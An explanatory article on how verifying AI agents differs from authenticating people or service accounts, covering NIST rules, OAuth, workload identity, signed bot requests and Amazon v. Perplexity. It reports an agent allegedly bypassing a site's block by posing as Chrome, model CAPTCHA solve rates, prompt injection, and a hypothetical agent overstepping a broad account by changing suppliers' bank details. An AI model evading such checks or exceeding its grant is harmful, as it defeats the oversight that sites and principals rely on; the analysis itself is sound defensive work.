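# Why verifying autonomous AI agents differs from authenticating people or service accounts

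## How people and programs prove who they are

Authentication is the process of establishing that the sender of a request to a computer system is who or what it claims to be. Online services usually authenticate people with a password and a phone, and programs with a secret key. Neither practice fits AI agents neatly. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and takes actions on outside systems in pursuit of a goal, such as booking travel, changing code or buying equipment. It sends requests at a program's speed, using authority delegated by a person or organisation (its principal), and its next request depends on what the model chooses at that moment. The service receiving the request (the verifier) must decide whether to trust it, using tools designed when every requester was either a person or a conventional program.

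As a running example, suppose a company needs 40 laptops and will pay at most $60,000. An employee could log in to a supplier's website and order them, or give an AI purchasing agent those requirements in a one-line instruction. The company also runs a script that checks its printers' toner levels every night and reorders from the same supplier when a cartridge runs low. On the supplier's server, all three orders may look much the same. Each is a request with a credential, which is whatever a requester presents to prove its identity or authority. But how much the supplier can safely conclude from that credential varies a good deal among the three.

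### Identification, authentication and authorization

Identification, authentication and authorization are distinct. Identification means that the requester gives an account name, an email address or some other identifier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the rules federal agencies follow to verify people online, and its *Glossary* defines an identifier as a data object that belongs to one entity in a given context and never to another. Authentication is proof that the requester is the entity it named. Authorization is the decision about what an authenticated requester may do.

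When the employee types an email address at the supplier's site, the address identifies an account. A password and a code from a phone then authenticate the employee as the account's holder. The last step is authorization, in which the supplier's system checks whether the account may order $60,000 of goods on company credit. One step can succeed while another fails. A thief with the password and the phone will pass authentication, and an honest employee whose account has no spending limit can order 400 laptops through a typing error.

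Authentication has a narrower meaning in formal definitions than in everyday usage. In NIST's terms, the claimant proves possession and control of an authenticator, such as a password or a hardware key, that the service has already linked to an account. From this, the verifier infers, usually correctly, that the right person holds the authenticator.

### How a service checks a person

Verifying a person starts before the first login. In NIST's *Digital Identity Model*, an applicant first submits evidence of identity, such as a driver's licence. The organisation that will issue the account works out which individual this is and checks that the evidence is genuine and accurate. If the checks succeed, it opens an account and registers one or more authenticators to it. This is called enrolment, and every later login depends on it, because a login can only show that the same party has come back.

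How much of this a service needs depends on the stakes. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Proud-Madruga et al., 2025), the volume that frames NIST's rules, allows anonymous or pseudonymous accounts where nobody needs to know the real-life person. The laptop buyer's employer does most of the identity management. It checked the buyer's papers at hiring, opened the account in the first week, and will suspend it when the buyer leaves.

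At login, a person presents one or more factors, which can be something you know (a password), something you have (a phone or a hardware key) or something you are (a fingerprint or a face). A password plus a PIN counts as a single factor because both are things you know. Under NIST's rules, a fingerprint must be used together with a physical device.

Riskier services should ask for more, and NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* sets out three grades. The lowest accepts one factor. The middle grade requires two different ones. The highest requires a device holding a private key that nobody can export, together with a second factor such as a password or fingerprint. A device of this sort works by challenge and response:

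1. The verifier sends a value that it has never used before.
2. The device signs that value with its private key.
3. The verifier checks the signature with the matching public key, which it has had on file since enrolment.

The private key is never sent, and an attacker who records the exchange cannot reuse it to log in later. The highest grade also requires "authentication intent", which means the person must act, typically by pressing a button, so that malware on the computer cannot secretly use the key while its owner is away.

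After a successful login, the service starts a session so that the person doesn't have to log in again for every click. It issues a session secret, a random string of at least 64 bits, which the browser usually keeps in a cookie and sends back with each request. From then on, the service checks the string and assumes that whoever sends it is the person who logged in. NIST's *Session Management* recommends this over constant checking because people who must keep presenting credentials find workarounds that defeat the purpose of the checks.

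Sessions have to end, and the person then has to log in again. This confirms that they are still there and have not, in NIST's example, walked away without logging out. At the highest grade, NIST caps sessions at 12 hours and recommends closing them after 15 idle minutes. It recommends limits of 24 hours and one idle hour at the middle grade, and 30 days at the lowest.

A "subject" in the guidelines is a natural person. Temoshok and colleagues note that the guidelines do not explicitly address machine-to-machine authentication, or access to application programming interfaces (APIs, the requests a service accepts from software) on a subject's behalf. An agent that orders laptops for an employee will often do both.

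### How a service checks a program

The toner script runs at two in the morning, when nobody is there to scan a fingerprint or approve a login on a phone. It uses a service account, which is an account for a program rather than a person. According to Google Cloud's guide to securing service accounts, they differ from user accounts in that they have no password, cannot be used to sign in through a browser, and are meant for software that runs without an end user's involvement. An employee's account lasts from hiring to departure, but a service account is tied to an application, so Google Cloud advises companies to manage the account and the application as one unit and remove them together.

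The crudest way for the script to prove that it may use the account is with an API key, a long secret string that the supplier issues once and the script sends with every request. Anyone who copies the string can do whatever the script can do. According to Identiverse, a conference on digital identity, such a key typically gives lasting and fairly broad access, and may still work long after the task it was created for has ended. The key also has no field for recording which user approved an action or when that approval expires.

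A certificate is stronger than a shared secret because the verifier stores no secret that a thief could steal and reuse. It is a digital document signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that the verifier already trusts, to confirm that a public key belongs to a particular name. The program presents the certificate and then proves that it holds the matching private key, as an employee's hardware key does.

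A program can also exchange its long-lived credential for a short-lived one. It authenticates to an authorization server, which issues an access token, a usually short-lived credential that grants stated permissions. The program then presents the token to the service it needs to use. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, called this the client credentials grant and meant it mainly for programs acting on their own behalf. Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* describes a version in which the program signs a statement with the service account's key and exchanges it for a token, but recommends avoiding such keys where possible because a badly managed key is a security risk. On Google Cloud, it is more common to attach the service account to a machine, so that any application running there gets short-lived credentials automatically. The software is then trusted because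 of where it runs, and stricter systems require attestation, which is evidence about what is running and where, before they issue credentials.

Service accounts have well-known weaknesses. Google Cloud's audit logs record which service account made a change but not which application used it, so an investigator may be unable to tell apart two applications that share an account. This is the reason for the advice to create a separate account for each application. Service accounts also tend to accumulate permissions as their applications grow, and people forget to remove the old ones. Some Google Cloud services create a default account that can read and modify everything in a project unless an administrator has turned off the automatic grant of that access.

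All this is tolerable because the program is predictable. An engineer can read the toner script, see that it orders four kinds of cartridge from one supplier, and give its account permission to do only that. According to Identiverse, even complicated integrations usually follow deterministic paths that engineers designed. If the credential is safe and nobody has tampered with the code, the supplier has a fair idea of what the script will request tomorrow night.

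### How a user lends limited access to an application

Sometimes a program needs to act on a person's account, as when a budgeting application reads a customer's bank transactions. Hardt listed several problems with having the customer type the bank password into the application. The application has to store the password, typically in readable form, and it can do everything the customer can do. The customer can't cut off that application alone, because changing the password also cuts off every other application that uses it. A break-in at any of them exposes the whole account.

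OAuth, the standard that Hardt edited, replaces the shared password with an access token made for the purpose. A successor that tidies up a decade of amendments was still a draft in October 2026. In that draft Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026), in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, use the bank case as their example, and the usual flow runs like this:

1. The application sends the customer to the bank's authorization server with a request, say, to read transactions.
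2. The customer logs in there, with whatever factors the bank demands, and approves the request. The application never sees the password.
3. The authorization server sends the customer back to the application with a temporary code.
4. The application passes the code to the authorization server, authenticates itself if it has credentials of its own, and receives an access token.
5. The application presents the token to the server that holds the transactions, which validates it and returns the data.

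The token's scope is the set of actions and resources it permits, which here includes reading but not payments. OAuth itself doesn't define any scopes, so whoever runs the authorization server must define them. The employee could therefore grant an application "laptop orders up to $60,000" only if the supplier has built a scope for that. The application may also receive a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens after the old one expires without asking the customer again.

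Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who gets hold of them. Hardt and colleagues recommend tying each token to its sender by requiring the sender to show that it holds the private key the token refers to, which is called proof of possession.

Two features of OAuth matter a great deal for agents. First, it is an authorization protocol and does not by itself establish the user's identity or presence. (OpenID Connect, a widely used extension, adds the login.) NIST forbids services from treating an access token alone as a sign that the user is present, because the token may stay valid long after the user has left. Second, as Hardt and colleagues explain, the authorization server evaluates the access policy when it creates the token. The service that later receives the token need only validate it, without evaluating the policy again.

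### What an AI agent does

*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation (South, 2025), distinguishes agents, which act on decisions a model makes while they are running, from conventional programs, which follow rules written beforehand. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), describes the same process as an architecture in which the system takes in instructions, uses them to gather more context, processes the results, may take some action, and returns a response. The agent calls the model several times along the way.

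An agent runs in a loop. The model reads its context, which contains the instructions and everything added since, and picks an action. The surrounding software carries out the action and adds the result to the context. The model then picks again, until it stops.

Suppose the purchasing agent searches the usual supplier's catalogue and finds a suitable laptop at $1,420, but only 25 are in stock. Buying those would cost $35,500 and leave $24,500 for the other 15, or about $1,630 each. The agent finds a second supplier with 15 comparable machines at $1,560 and places both orders for a total of $58,900. The result is sensible and within the limit, but no engineer wrote a rule about splitting orders, and the employee never mentioned a second supplier. That supplier has now received a $23,400 order from software it may never have dealt with. The agent is also non-deterministic, meaning that the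 same input can lead to different outputs on different runs. Given the same instruction again, it might wait for new stock or choose a cheaper model.

The instruction also differs in kind. When the employee places the order personally, the final click on a page showing 40 laptops and a price clearly records what the employee wanted. South contrasts such clicks and form entries with the sentences, scanned invoices, and forwarded email threads that people give agents. The agent must infer from these what its principal wants and how much authority it has. "Buy 40 laptops" doesn't specify the brand, the delivery date, the warranty, or whether refurbished machines are acceptable.

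Existing methods still work for some agents. South treats an agent that calls outside services as essentially another client application, and judges that OAuth 2.1 works well when the agent stays inside one organisation's systems and the user is waiting for the answer. Problems arise when an agent crosses between organisations, works with a lot of autonomy, or carries on after the user has gone. The laptop order involves two outside suppliers, and the employee may well be away while the agent works.

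### What the older methods assume

The checks for people and for programs look different, but they rely on the same five assumptions, most of which the standards leave unstated. None of these assumptions has ever held perfectly. People share passwords, and companies let several applications use one service account. A lapse in one assumption was tolerable while the others held. For example, a shared service account still runs code that an engineer can read, whereas an agent can strain all five assumptions in a single order.

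1. An account stands for one body or one fixed program. This is why a log entry that names the account is usually enough to find whoever acted. A company could run 50 copies of its purchasing agent under one account, each with different instructions and a different history of things read. (Whether agents then need a new kind of account is a question of its own.)

2. A consenting user is present. The button on the hardware key, the idle timeout and the OAuth approval page all suppose a human being who is paying attention at the moment that counts. Refresh tokens already stretched this, although the budgeting application that holds one goes on doing the narrow thing its user approved. The employee approves the laptop purchase before anyone, the agent included, has found out that it will take two suppliers.

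3. Authority passes across one step. In the basic OAuth grant a user authorizes an application, and the application calls the service. Longer chains do exist, and Google Cloud warns of service accounts that can impersonate others from project to project, gaining permissions as they go, but it treats them as a fault to find and limit. A purchasing agent may pass the price comparison to a sub-agent, another agent that does part of the task, as an ordinary way of working.

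4. Either the code shows what the requester will do, or personal accountability restrains it. The supplier can rely on the toner script because of how somebody wrote it. It can rely on the employee for another reason: an employee who spends $90,000 against a limit of $60,000 will have to explain it to a manager, and knows that beforehand. Reading the purchasing agent's code reveals the loop but not the choices, and the agent has no job to lose. Booth and colleagues put the resulting problem as an open question to industry: how to establish least privilege, the rule that a requester gets only the permissions its task needs, when nobody can fully predict the required actions at deployment.

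5. One check at the start covers what follows. Twelve hours is an acceptable session for a person, who can only get through so much in a working day, and a nightly script could run for years on one key because every night is like the last. An agent can send hundreds of requests within the 15 minutes after which a strict service would log out an idle human, and it need never be idle. Any page it reads in that time can change what it asks for next.

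## Choosing what kind of account an agent gets

Before the purchasing agent can order laptops, someone at the company has to decide which account it will use with the supplier. The choice matters because the supplier can only set rules for, suspend or investigate a party it can tell apart from others. There are five broad options, shown here for the order of 25 laptops from the usual supplier.

| Account | Who appears in the supplier's log | How to stop the agent alone |
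|---|---|---|
| The employee's own login | The employee | Change the employee's password |
| A shared service account or key | The company's ordering system | Not possible: replacing the key also stops the toner script |
| A service account with agent details attached | The ordering system, with a label such as "purchasing agent, copy 12" | Refuse that label, if the supplier checks labels |
| An identity derived from the employee's | The agent, acting for the employee | Withdraw the employee's grant to the agent |
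| An independent identity | The agent | Suspend the agent's account |

### What the supplier can tell from each account

Giving the agent the employee's login takes the least work, but it also gives the supplier the least information about who is acting. This is called impersonation, because the agent uses the employee's credentials and the supplier sees only the employee. If the agent buys the wrong machines, the employee can truthfully deny having placed the order, but the supplier's records will show that the employee placed it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, warns that sharing credentials this way leaves gaps in accountability, which matter most in fields such as finance and health that need proof of who carried out a transaction. An agent running under the employee's local account on the employee's own computer causes the same problem without anyone sharing a password,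 since it can use whatever the employee is entitled to use.

Sometimes an agent has to impersonate its user, because many older systems accept passwords and have no way to record that one party is acting for another. In Unmitigated Risk's *Agents Are More Like Humans Than Workloads*, Ryan Hurst expects this to continue and admits to having no good answer to the loss of accountability.

With a shared service account, the supplier at least knows that it is dealing with the company's software, but it can no longer spot a stolen key as easily. When only the toner script used the account, an order for 25 laptops would have been a clear sign of theft. Once an agent uses the account too, the same order might be legitimate. Reusing an account to save time is a common mistake. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a team on a tight deadline that gives a purchasing agent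 an existing account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has awarded contracts without competition, renewed others at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details while tidying up data.

The company could keep the service account and attach details to it, such as the agent's name, its software version and the person responsible for it. In NIST's concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask industry which details are essential. It also matters a great deal who vouches for them. If the agent's software writes the details into each request itself, any other program with the key can write the same ones. If the company's identity system checks and signs them instead, the supplier can rely on them as far as it trusts the company.

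Even an accurate label describes only how someone set the agent up. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that an agent's instructions, tools and credentials can all change while the underlying model stays the same. An attacker can also redirect the agent without changing its label by using prompt injection, which means placing text in something the agent reads so that it follows someone other than its principal.

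An identity derived from the employee's gives the supplier both the agent's name and the name of the employee it acts for. This is delegation, in which one party acts under another's authority but can still be identified separately. The supplier can apply the employee's spending limit, or a lower one for the agent, and the company can revoke the agent's access while the employee keeps working. The supplier still can't tell whether the employee asked for these 25 laptops or only for "some laptops". An agent that restocks a whole department every night may also have no suitable employee to derive its identity from, and if its authority comes from an employee who leaves, the restocking should stop too.

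An independent identity suits the restocking agent better. The agent has its own account, limits and history, as a new colleague would, and doesn't depend on one employee staying. The supplier might allow it $2,000 an order at first and raise the limit once it has a good record. However, the supplier can't tell from the account alone who the agent is acting for on a given day. Otsuka and colleagues note that an agent has no legal personhood, so its authority always comes from a person or an organisation. Bradshaw therefore wants every agent to have a named sponsor.

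A company can combine the last two options by giving the agent a lasting account of its own and having an employee delegate authority to it for each job. NIST similarly recommends that agents have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, all tied to the user or system that operates them.

### What organisations actually choose

Many organisations do not follow that advice. Otsuka and colleagues report that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. The figures come from a report by Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing APIs and agents and so benefits if customers find the situation alarming.

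Its announcement of the report describes a survey of 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents, but doesn't explain how they were chosen. The announcement includes neither percentage, so it is unclear whether the figures come from this survey. Otsuka and colleagues also treat the two figures as shares of a single total, with borrowed human credentials making up the rest. That may be wrong, since a company can give some agents their own identities and run others on a shared key.

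Gravitee describes 1.5 million agents as "at risk of going rogue", roughly half of an estimated 3 million at large British and American firms. It means that nobody actively monitors or secures these agents, not that they have misbehaved. Gravitee also reports that 88% of firms had, or suspected they had, a security or privacy incident involving agents in the past year.

In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and Strata, an identity-software company, 44% of respondents used or planned to use static API keys for agents, and 43% usernames and passwords. Shared service accounts were also among the most common methods. Only 21% of organisations kept a real-time list of their agents, and without one it is hard to give every agent its own account.

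Both surveys have a vendor behind them, and I would not lean on any single percentage.

Both still show that shared keys and passwords are common. According to NIST, this is because a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a trial working.

### The case for treating agents as workloads

Specialists disagree about whether agents need a new kind of identity at all. The most developed argument that they don't is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, start from the claim that an agent is a workload, meaning a running program that can hold its own identity. They call their model the Agent Identity Management System, or AIMS, and build it from existing standards and others still in development. For the laptop order it would work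 roughly like this:

1. The company gives the running agent exactly one identifier, which is unique within the company's systems.
2. The company's infrastructure checks the agent's software and surroundings, then issues a short-lived credential tied to that identifier.
3. The agent uses the credential to authenticate to an authorization server that the supplier trusts.
4. The server issues an OAuth access token. If the employee has approved the access, the token names both the agent and the employee. If the agent is acting on its own behalf, no employee is involved.
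5. The supplier uses those names, along with the token's other contents and its own policy, to decide whether to accept the order.

The draft bars the language model from accessing any of these credentials. The program around the model holds them, so a malicious web page can't get the model to reveal them. This separation is one advantage of the workload view, in which the supplier authenticates an ordinary program using methods engineers already understand, and that program calls the model.

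However, the draft doesn't cover the hardest part of the laptop order, which is working out what "buy 40 laptops for up to $60,000" should allow the agent to do, including at a supplier nobody had in mind. Kasselman and colleagues call the agent's task its "mission" and expect a planning step to turn it into a list of permissions, but they leave open how.

In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues described the draft as an individual submission with unfinished security sections. The July version has a short security section that mostly refers readers to the standards the draft combines. By September, the IETF's working group on workload identity (WIMSE) had adopted the work, and the IETF's record for the draft by Kasselman and colleagues now points to a successor, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text, not that the text is a standard.

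NIST also recommends starting with existing standards. Its August post describes many of the problems with agents as ones that identity management has had for decades: shared credentials, long-lived keys and permissions that are far too broad. But NIST accepts that agents create new difficulties too, because they can try many routes to a goal and may find forgotten credentials along the way.

NIST has not settled on detailed guidance. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counts more than 600 formal responses to the February concept paper. In October, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, continued the series that the August post began. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces a summary of the comments and invites feedback on a rolling basis. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and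 "SI" stands for Super Intelligence, which the page now uses where the concept paper wrote "AI".)

### The case for a new kind of identity

Otsuka and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They compare people and agents on four dimensions and argue that extending systems made for humans will fail, so designers must build identity for agents from first principles. The first three columns below summarise their comparison, and the last adds the toner script, which they do not consider.

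| Dimension | Person | AI agent | Toner script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substrate | A living body | Model, instructions and credentials, all changeable | Code and credentials, all changeable |
| Persistence | Continuous through life | The model lasts, but its working context often resets | The code lasts, but each run starts afresh |
| Verifiability | Stable features such as fingerprints | No stable behaviour to check against | Same input, same order |
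| Legal standing | Rights of their own | None; authority comes from a person or organisation | None; authority comes from a person or organisation |

The extra column weakens the argument because it shows that the agent differs from the script only in verifiability. Both differ from a person in much the same way in substrate, persistence and legal standing, and companies have been giving identities to scripts for years.

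The comparison mixes identity with behaviour. A fingerprint shows who an employee is, but it isn't expected to predict what the employee will buy. Otsuka and colleagues define an agent's identity more broadly, as a continuing relationship between what the agent is declared to be and what it is observed to do. Under that definition, existing credentials are bound to fall short. Someone who prefers to keep identity and behaviour separate can accept all their facts about agents and conclude that the supplier needs better authorization and monitoring.

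Their own review of the standards fits this second reading rather well. They rate workload identity as ready for production, but only for establishing identity. They find the serious gaps in authorization and delegation, especially once authority passes through several agents.

Hurst's argument for something new is different, and I think stronger.

The choice of account depends more on where an agent works than on what it is. A robot arm on an assembly line has a fixed set of bins to reach for, and the factory can stop it if it reaches for any other. A consultant hired to improve efficiency has a badge, a brief and some limits, but finds out along the way which rooms to visit. In Hurst's view, workload identity was designed for software that works like the robot arm. It works when a company knows all its programs and which of them should communicate with each other. The purchasing agent stopped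 meeting those conditions when it found a second supplier.

Agents therefore need delegation, consent and permissions that can grow during a task, features that Hurst traces to systems built for people. Adding them to workload identity would mean rebuilding human identity "with extra steps". Hurst concedes that the workload model works reasonably well for short, well-defined jobs, such as fixing one software bug, and that these make up most of what agents do today. Hurst's argument becomes stronger as tasks get longer and more open-ended.

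The two camps agree more than they seem to. Kasselman and colleagues use workload identity to establish which agent is calling, then use OAuth's delegation and consent to establish what it may do. Hurst also places the authorization of agents in a layer above the one that checks the software. They disagree about whether OAuth is suited to authorizing agents. Hurst thinks it depends too heavily on applications registering in advance, and notes that Hardt, who edited the original standard, has started a new protocol for agents called AAuth instead of extending OAuth. Kasselman and colleagues point to a proposed addition to OAuth that lets an agent's operator publish the agent's details at a web address, where a supplier that has never dealt with the agent can look them up.

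### Whether anything about agents is new

Booth and colleagues asked industry how AI agents differ from other software agents, and from microservices, which are applications made up of many small programs that call one another. Taken one at a time, the usual answers are not very convincing:

- Agents are fast, but so is the toner script.
- Agents act on borrowed authority, but so does the budgeting application.
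- Agents create other agents, but programs have always started other programs, and workload identity already has to cope with containers that appear and vanish within minutes.
- Agents make unexpected choices, but so do people. An employee given the same instruction on two different mornings might well buy different laptops.

The combination is harder to dismiss. The purchasing agent is as fast as the script but doesn't run fixed code, and it makes surprising choices with "neither liability nor common sense" to hold it back, as Hurst puts it.

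But security teams have seen this combination before, in intruders using stolen service accounts. Such an intruder also moves quickly on someone else's authority and chooses each step based on what the last one revealed. Hurst accepts that an agent's exploration can look just like an attacker's, and that only proper authorization and oversight separate the two. Agents may be new mainly in that the company wants this behaviour to continue, even though its existing defences were designed to stop it.

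That is a good reason to change how a supplier authorizes and monitors an agent, but a weaker reason to invent a new kind of account. For the laptop order, existing methods can sensibly give the agent its own identity, with authority from the employee for this purchase only, if the supplier supports this. If the supplier's website accepts only an employee's password, the agent will have to log in as the employee, and the supplier will need some other way to detect that no employee is present.

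## Telling an agent from a person

A company knows when it uses a purchasing agent, but its supplier often doesn't. Other shops and banks on the public web have the same problem, because customers choose their own browsers and some browsers now have built-in agents.

### Why an agent passes the login checks

Comet, a browser that the AI company Perplexity released in 2025, includes an agent called the Assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon sued over it, and the court papers explain how it works. The main ones are Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, which is the appeals court's opinion, and a brief supporting Perplexity by McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection*. If the employee used the Assistant to order the 25 laptops, the order would go roughly like this:

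1. The employee logs in to the supplier's site, which sends back a session cookie. The browser stores it on the employee's computer.
2. The employee tells the Assistant to buy 25 laptops.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for the next step.
4. The browser carries out that step and attaches the cookie to the request, as it does for every page.
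5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the Assistant has placed the order.

The supplier checks the cookie and finds it valid. Nobody has stolen anything, and every request comes from the employee's usual computer. According to McSherry and colleagues, Perplexity's servers never contact the shop directly and never receive the password.

How closely an agent resembles its user depends on which cookies and passwords they share. In Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, Eric Rescorla explains that an agent with none of the user's might as well be on another machine, while one with all of them is "basically the user". The second case is the impersonation described earlier, except that a customer sets it up with one download and the supplier has no say.

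Session limits don't help much either, because an agent never has to go idle. Asking for the password again may also fail if the browser has saved it. A code sent to the employee's phone does involve a person again, but that person may type it in without looking at the order.

### Puzzles and behavioural signals

The simplest clue is the user-agent string, a line in each request that names the browser. But the browser writes this line itself, and the supplier can't check it. Educated Guesswork notes that Chrome's string also contains the names "Mozilla" and "Safari", because some sites used to give unfamiliar browsers a worse page. Vivaldi and Brave, two smaller browsers, mostly copy Chrome's string for the same reason. A request labelled "Chrome" could therefore come from any of several browsers, whether a person or an agent is using it.

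Many sites use a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested people and agents on 225 puzzles of 20 kinds. People solved 93.3% and the best agent solved 40%. In November 2025 Roundtable, a company that sells bot detection, tried three models on Google's reCAPTCHA v2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and GPT-5 28%. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the figures are probably a minimum for today's agents.

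The puzzles are a weak barrier even against an agent that solves only 40% of them. If a site allows three attempts and each is independent, that agent gets through about 78% of the time. Sites can make the puzzles harder after a failure, but people would then fail more often too, and they already failed about one puzzle in 15 in the same test. A browser agent can also ask its user to solve the puzzle.

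Bot-detection services also score behaviour, such as mouse movements, typing rhythm, the pace of requests and the network they come from. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* reports that its system scored all the hidden Perplexity crawling it observed as automated, and that none of this traffic passed its challenges. However, Cloudflare sells this protection and could count only the crawlers it detected. Bulk crawlers are also easier to spot than an agent that places one order from a regular customer's computer. Behavioural scoring can also mistake people for bots, since someone using a screen reader or keyboard navigation may move through a page in ways that look automated.

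Still, a determined site operator can sometimes recognise a particular product. In September 2026, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, even though Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

### How an agent can declare itself

An agent that wants a site to recognise it can sign its requests. The IETF has a working group on this called Web Bot Auth. Its charter, IETF's *Web Bot Auth* (2025), lists reasons for both sides to want it: sites can manage access, and both sites and bots get some protection against impostors. The current draft is by Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. For an agent run by an outside company, the process would look like this:

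1. The agent's operator creates a key pair, keeps the private key, and publishes the public key in a directory at a standard address on its own website.
2. Before requesting a page, the agent's software chooses which parts of the request to sign, such as the supplier's domain name.
3. It signs those parts with the private key, along with details such as an expiry time, which limits how long a thief could reuse the signature.
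4. It adds three headers to the request. Signature-Input lists what the signature covers, Signature contains the signature itself, and Signature-Agent points to the operator's directory.
5. The supplier fetches the public key, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature against the request it received.
6. If the signature is valid, the supplier knows which operator's key signed the request and that nobody has altered the signed parts. It can then allow the request, slow it down or refuse it.

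A valid signature identifies the operator but not the employee, so proving that the employee authorized the purchase takes a separate check. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, notes that the client chooses what the signature covers. If the client leaves out the body of the order, someone who intercepts the request could change 25 laptops to 250 without invalidating the signature. An agent controlled by a prompt injection would also produce valid signatures.

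A missing signature proves even less, because the sender could be a person or an agent that hasn't declared itself. Web Bot Auth therefore separates declared agents from everyone else, and it can separate agents from people only if every agent takes part. Some already do, including ChatGPT Agent, which Cloudflare found signs its requests. In a related test, OpenAI's page fetcher stopped when a site disallowed crawling.

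Signing is harder for an agent like Comet's, which sends requests from the user's computer. If each copy of the browser contained the operator's private key, somebody would eventually extract it. The operator could instead keep the key on its servers and sign every request there, but it would see more of what its users do.

*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a file in which an operator states its agent's identity, the agent's purpose and how many requests to expect. The purpose is self-reported, though a site could hold the operator to it.

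The standard is behind schedule. The IETF group planned to submit its technical specifications for approval in April 2026, but it adopted the draft *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) only on September 1, according to the draft's history.

### Asking for proof of a person

A supplier can also ask for evidence of a human at important steps instead of trying to detect agents. One option is a passkey, a private key on the user's device that is unlocked with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, develops the standards behind it. The device uses the passkey to sign a site's challenge, as a hardware key does, and reports whether someone touched the device and whether it verified that person.

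For the laptop order, the supplier could let anyone or anything fill the basket, then ask for a passkey gesture before accepting an order above $5,000. An agent that controls only the browser can't press a finger to a sensor. This works even if the supplier never detects the agent, and it doesn't require the agent's operator to cooperate.

But the gesture shows only that someone approved a request from the site at that moment, not that they read the order. An employee who has asked an agent to buy laptops will expect a prompt and may approve it by habit, even if the agent has chosen the wrong laptops. The supplier can reduce this risk by showing the items and the total just before the prompt, ideally on a device the agent doesn't control. Asking for a gesture at every click would make the agent useless, so everything it does between prompts remains unchecked.

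A personhood credential is meant to keep one party from running thousands of fake customers. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a trusted issuer, such as a government, check that each applicant is a real person and give each person only one credential. Holders could prove to a site that they have a credential without revealing who they are, and sites couldn't link a holder's accounts by comparing records. A shop could use this to limit each person to one account or one discount.

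However, the holder can lend the credential to an agent, so it shows that a person is behind the account but not that a person is using it at that moment. The credential adds very little for the laptop supplier, which already knows its customer. It also gives issuers a lot of power, because anyone they refuse could lose access to sites that require it.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's lawsuit concerns an agent that did not declare itself. In October 2025, Amazon's lawyers sent Perplexity a letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), demanding that Comet's agent identify itself in Amazon's store and that Perplexity respect Amazon's decisions about what agents may do there. According to the letter, Comet presented itself as Google Chrome, and when Amazon blocked it in August 2025, Perplexity released a version that bypassed the block within 24 hours. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly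 changed the user-agent string to avoid the block.

Perplexity bases its position on the customer's permission. It argued in court that the Assistant has no intent beyond what its user asks for, and compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. In a statement quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), Perplexity said that credentials stay on the user's device and accused Amazon of being "more interested in serving you ads".

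Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, the district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. The court found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon".

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the injunction on August 4 without deciding whose permission should count. The hacking law punishes anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorization, and Smith concluded that, on these facts, the user accessed Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as a tool. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but the court held that doing so did not by itself amount to accessing Amazon's servers.

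Amazon's lawyer had argued that the user can't be acting alone, because the shopping stops if someone cuts the connection to Perplexity. Educated Guesswork answers that Perplexity could have put a smaller model on the user's computer, and the agent would then keep shopping with the connection cut. Amazon would have objected to that almost as much. The post also warns that, conversely, a vendor could use a customer's browser to send commands the customer never requested. Smith's opinion left open whether a company with such control might be liable.

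Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, reads the ruling a little too broadly, as meaning that shops can't use computer-crime laws against agents on a shopper's own machine. The court was judging Amazon's chances of winning at an early stage, limited its decision to the evidence before it, and said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

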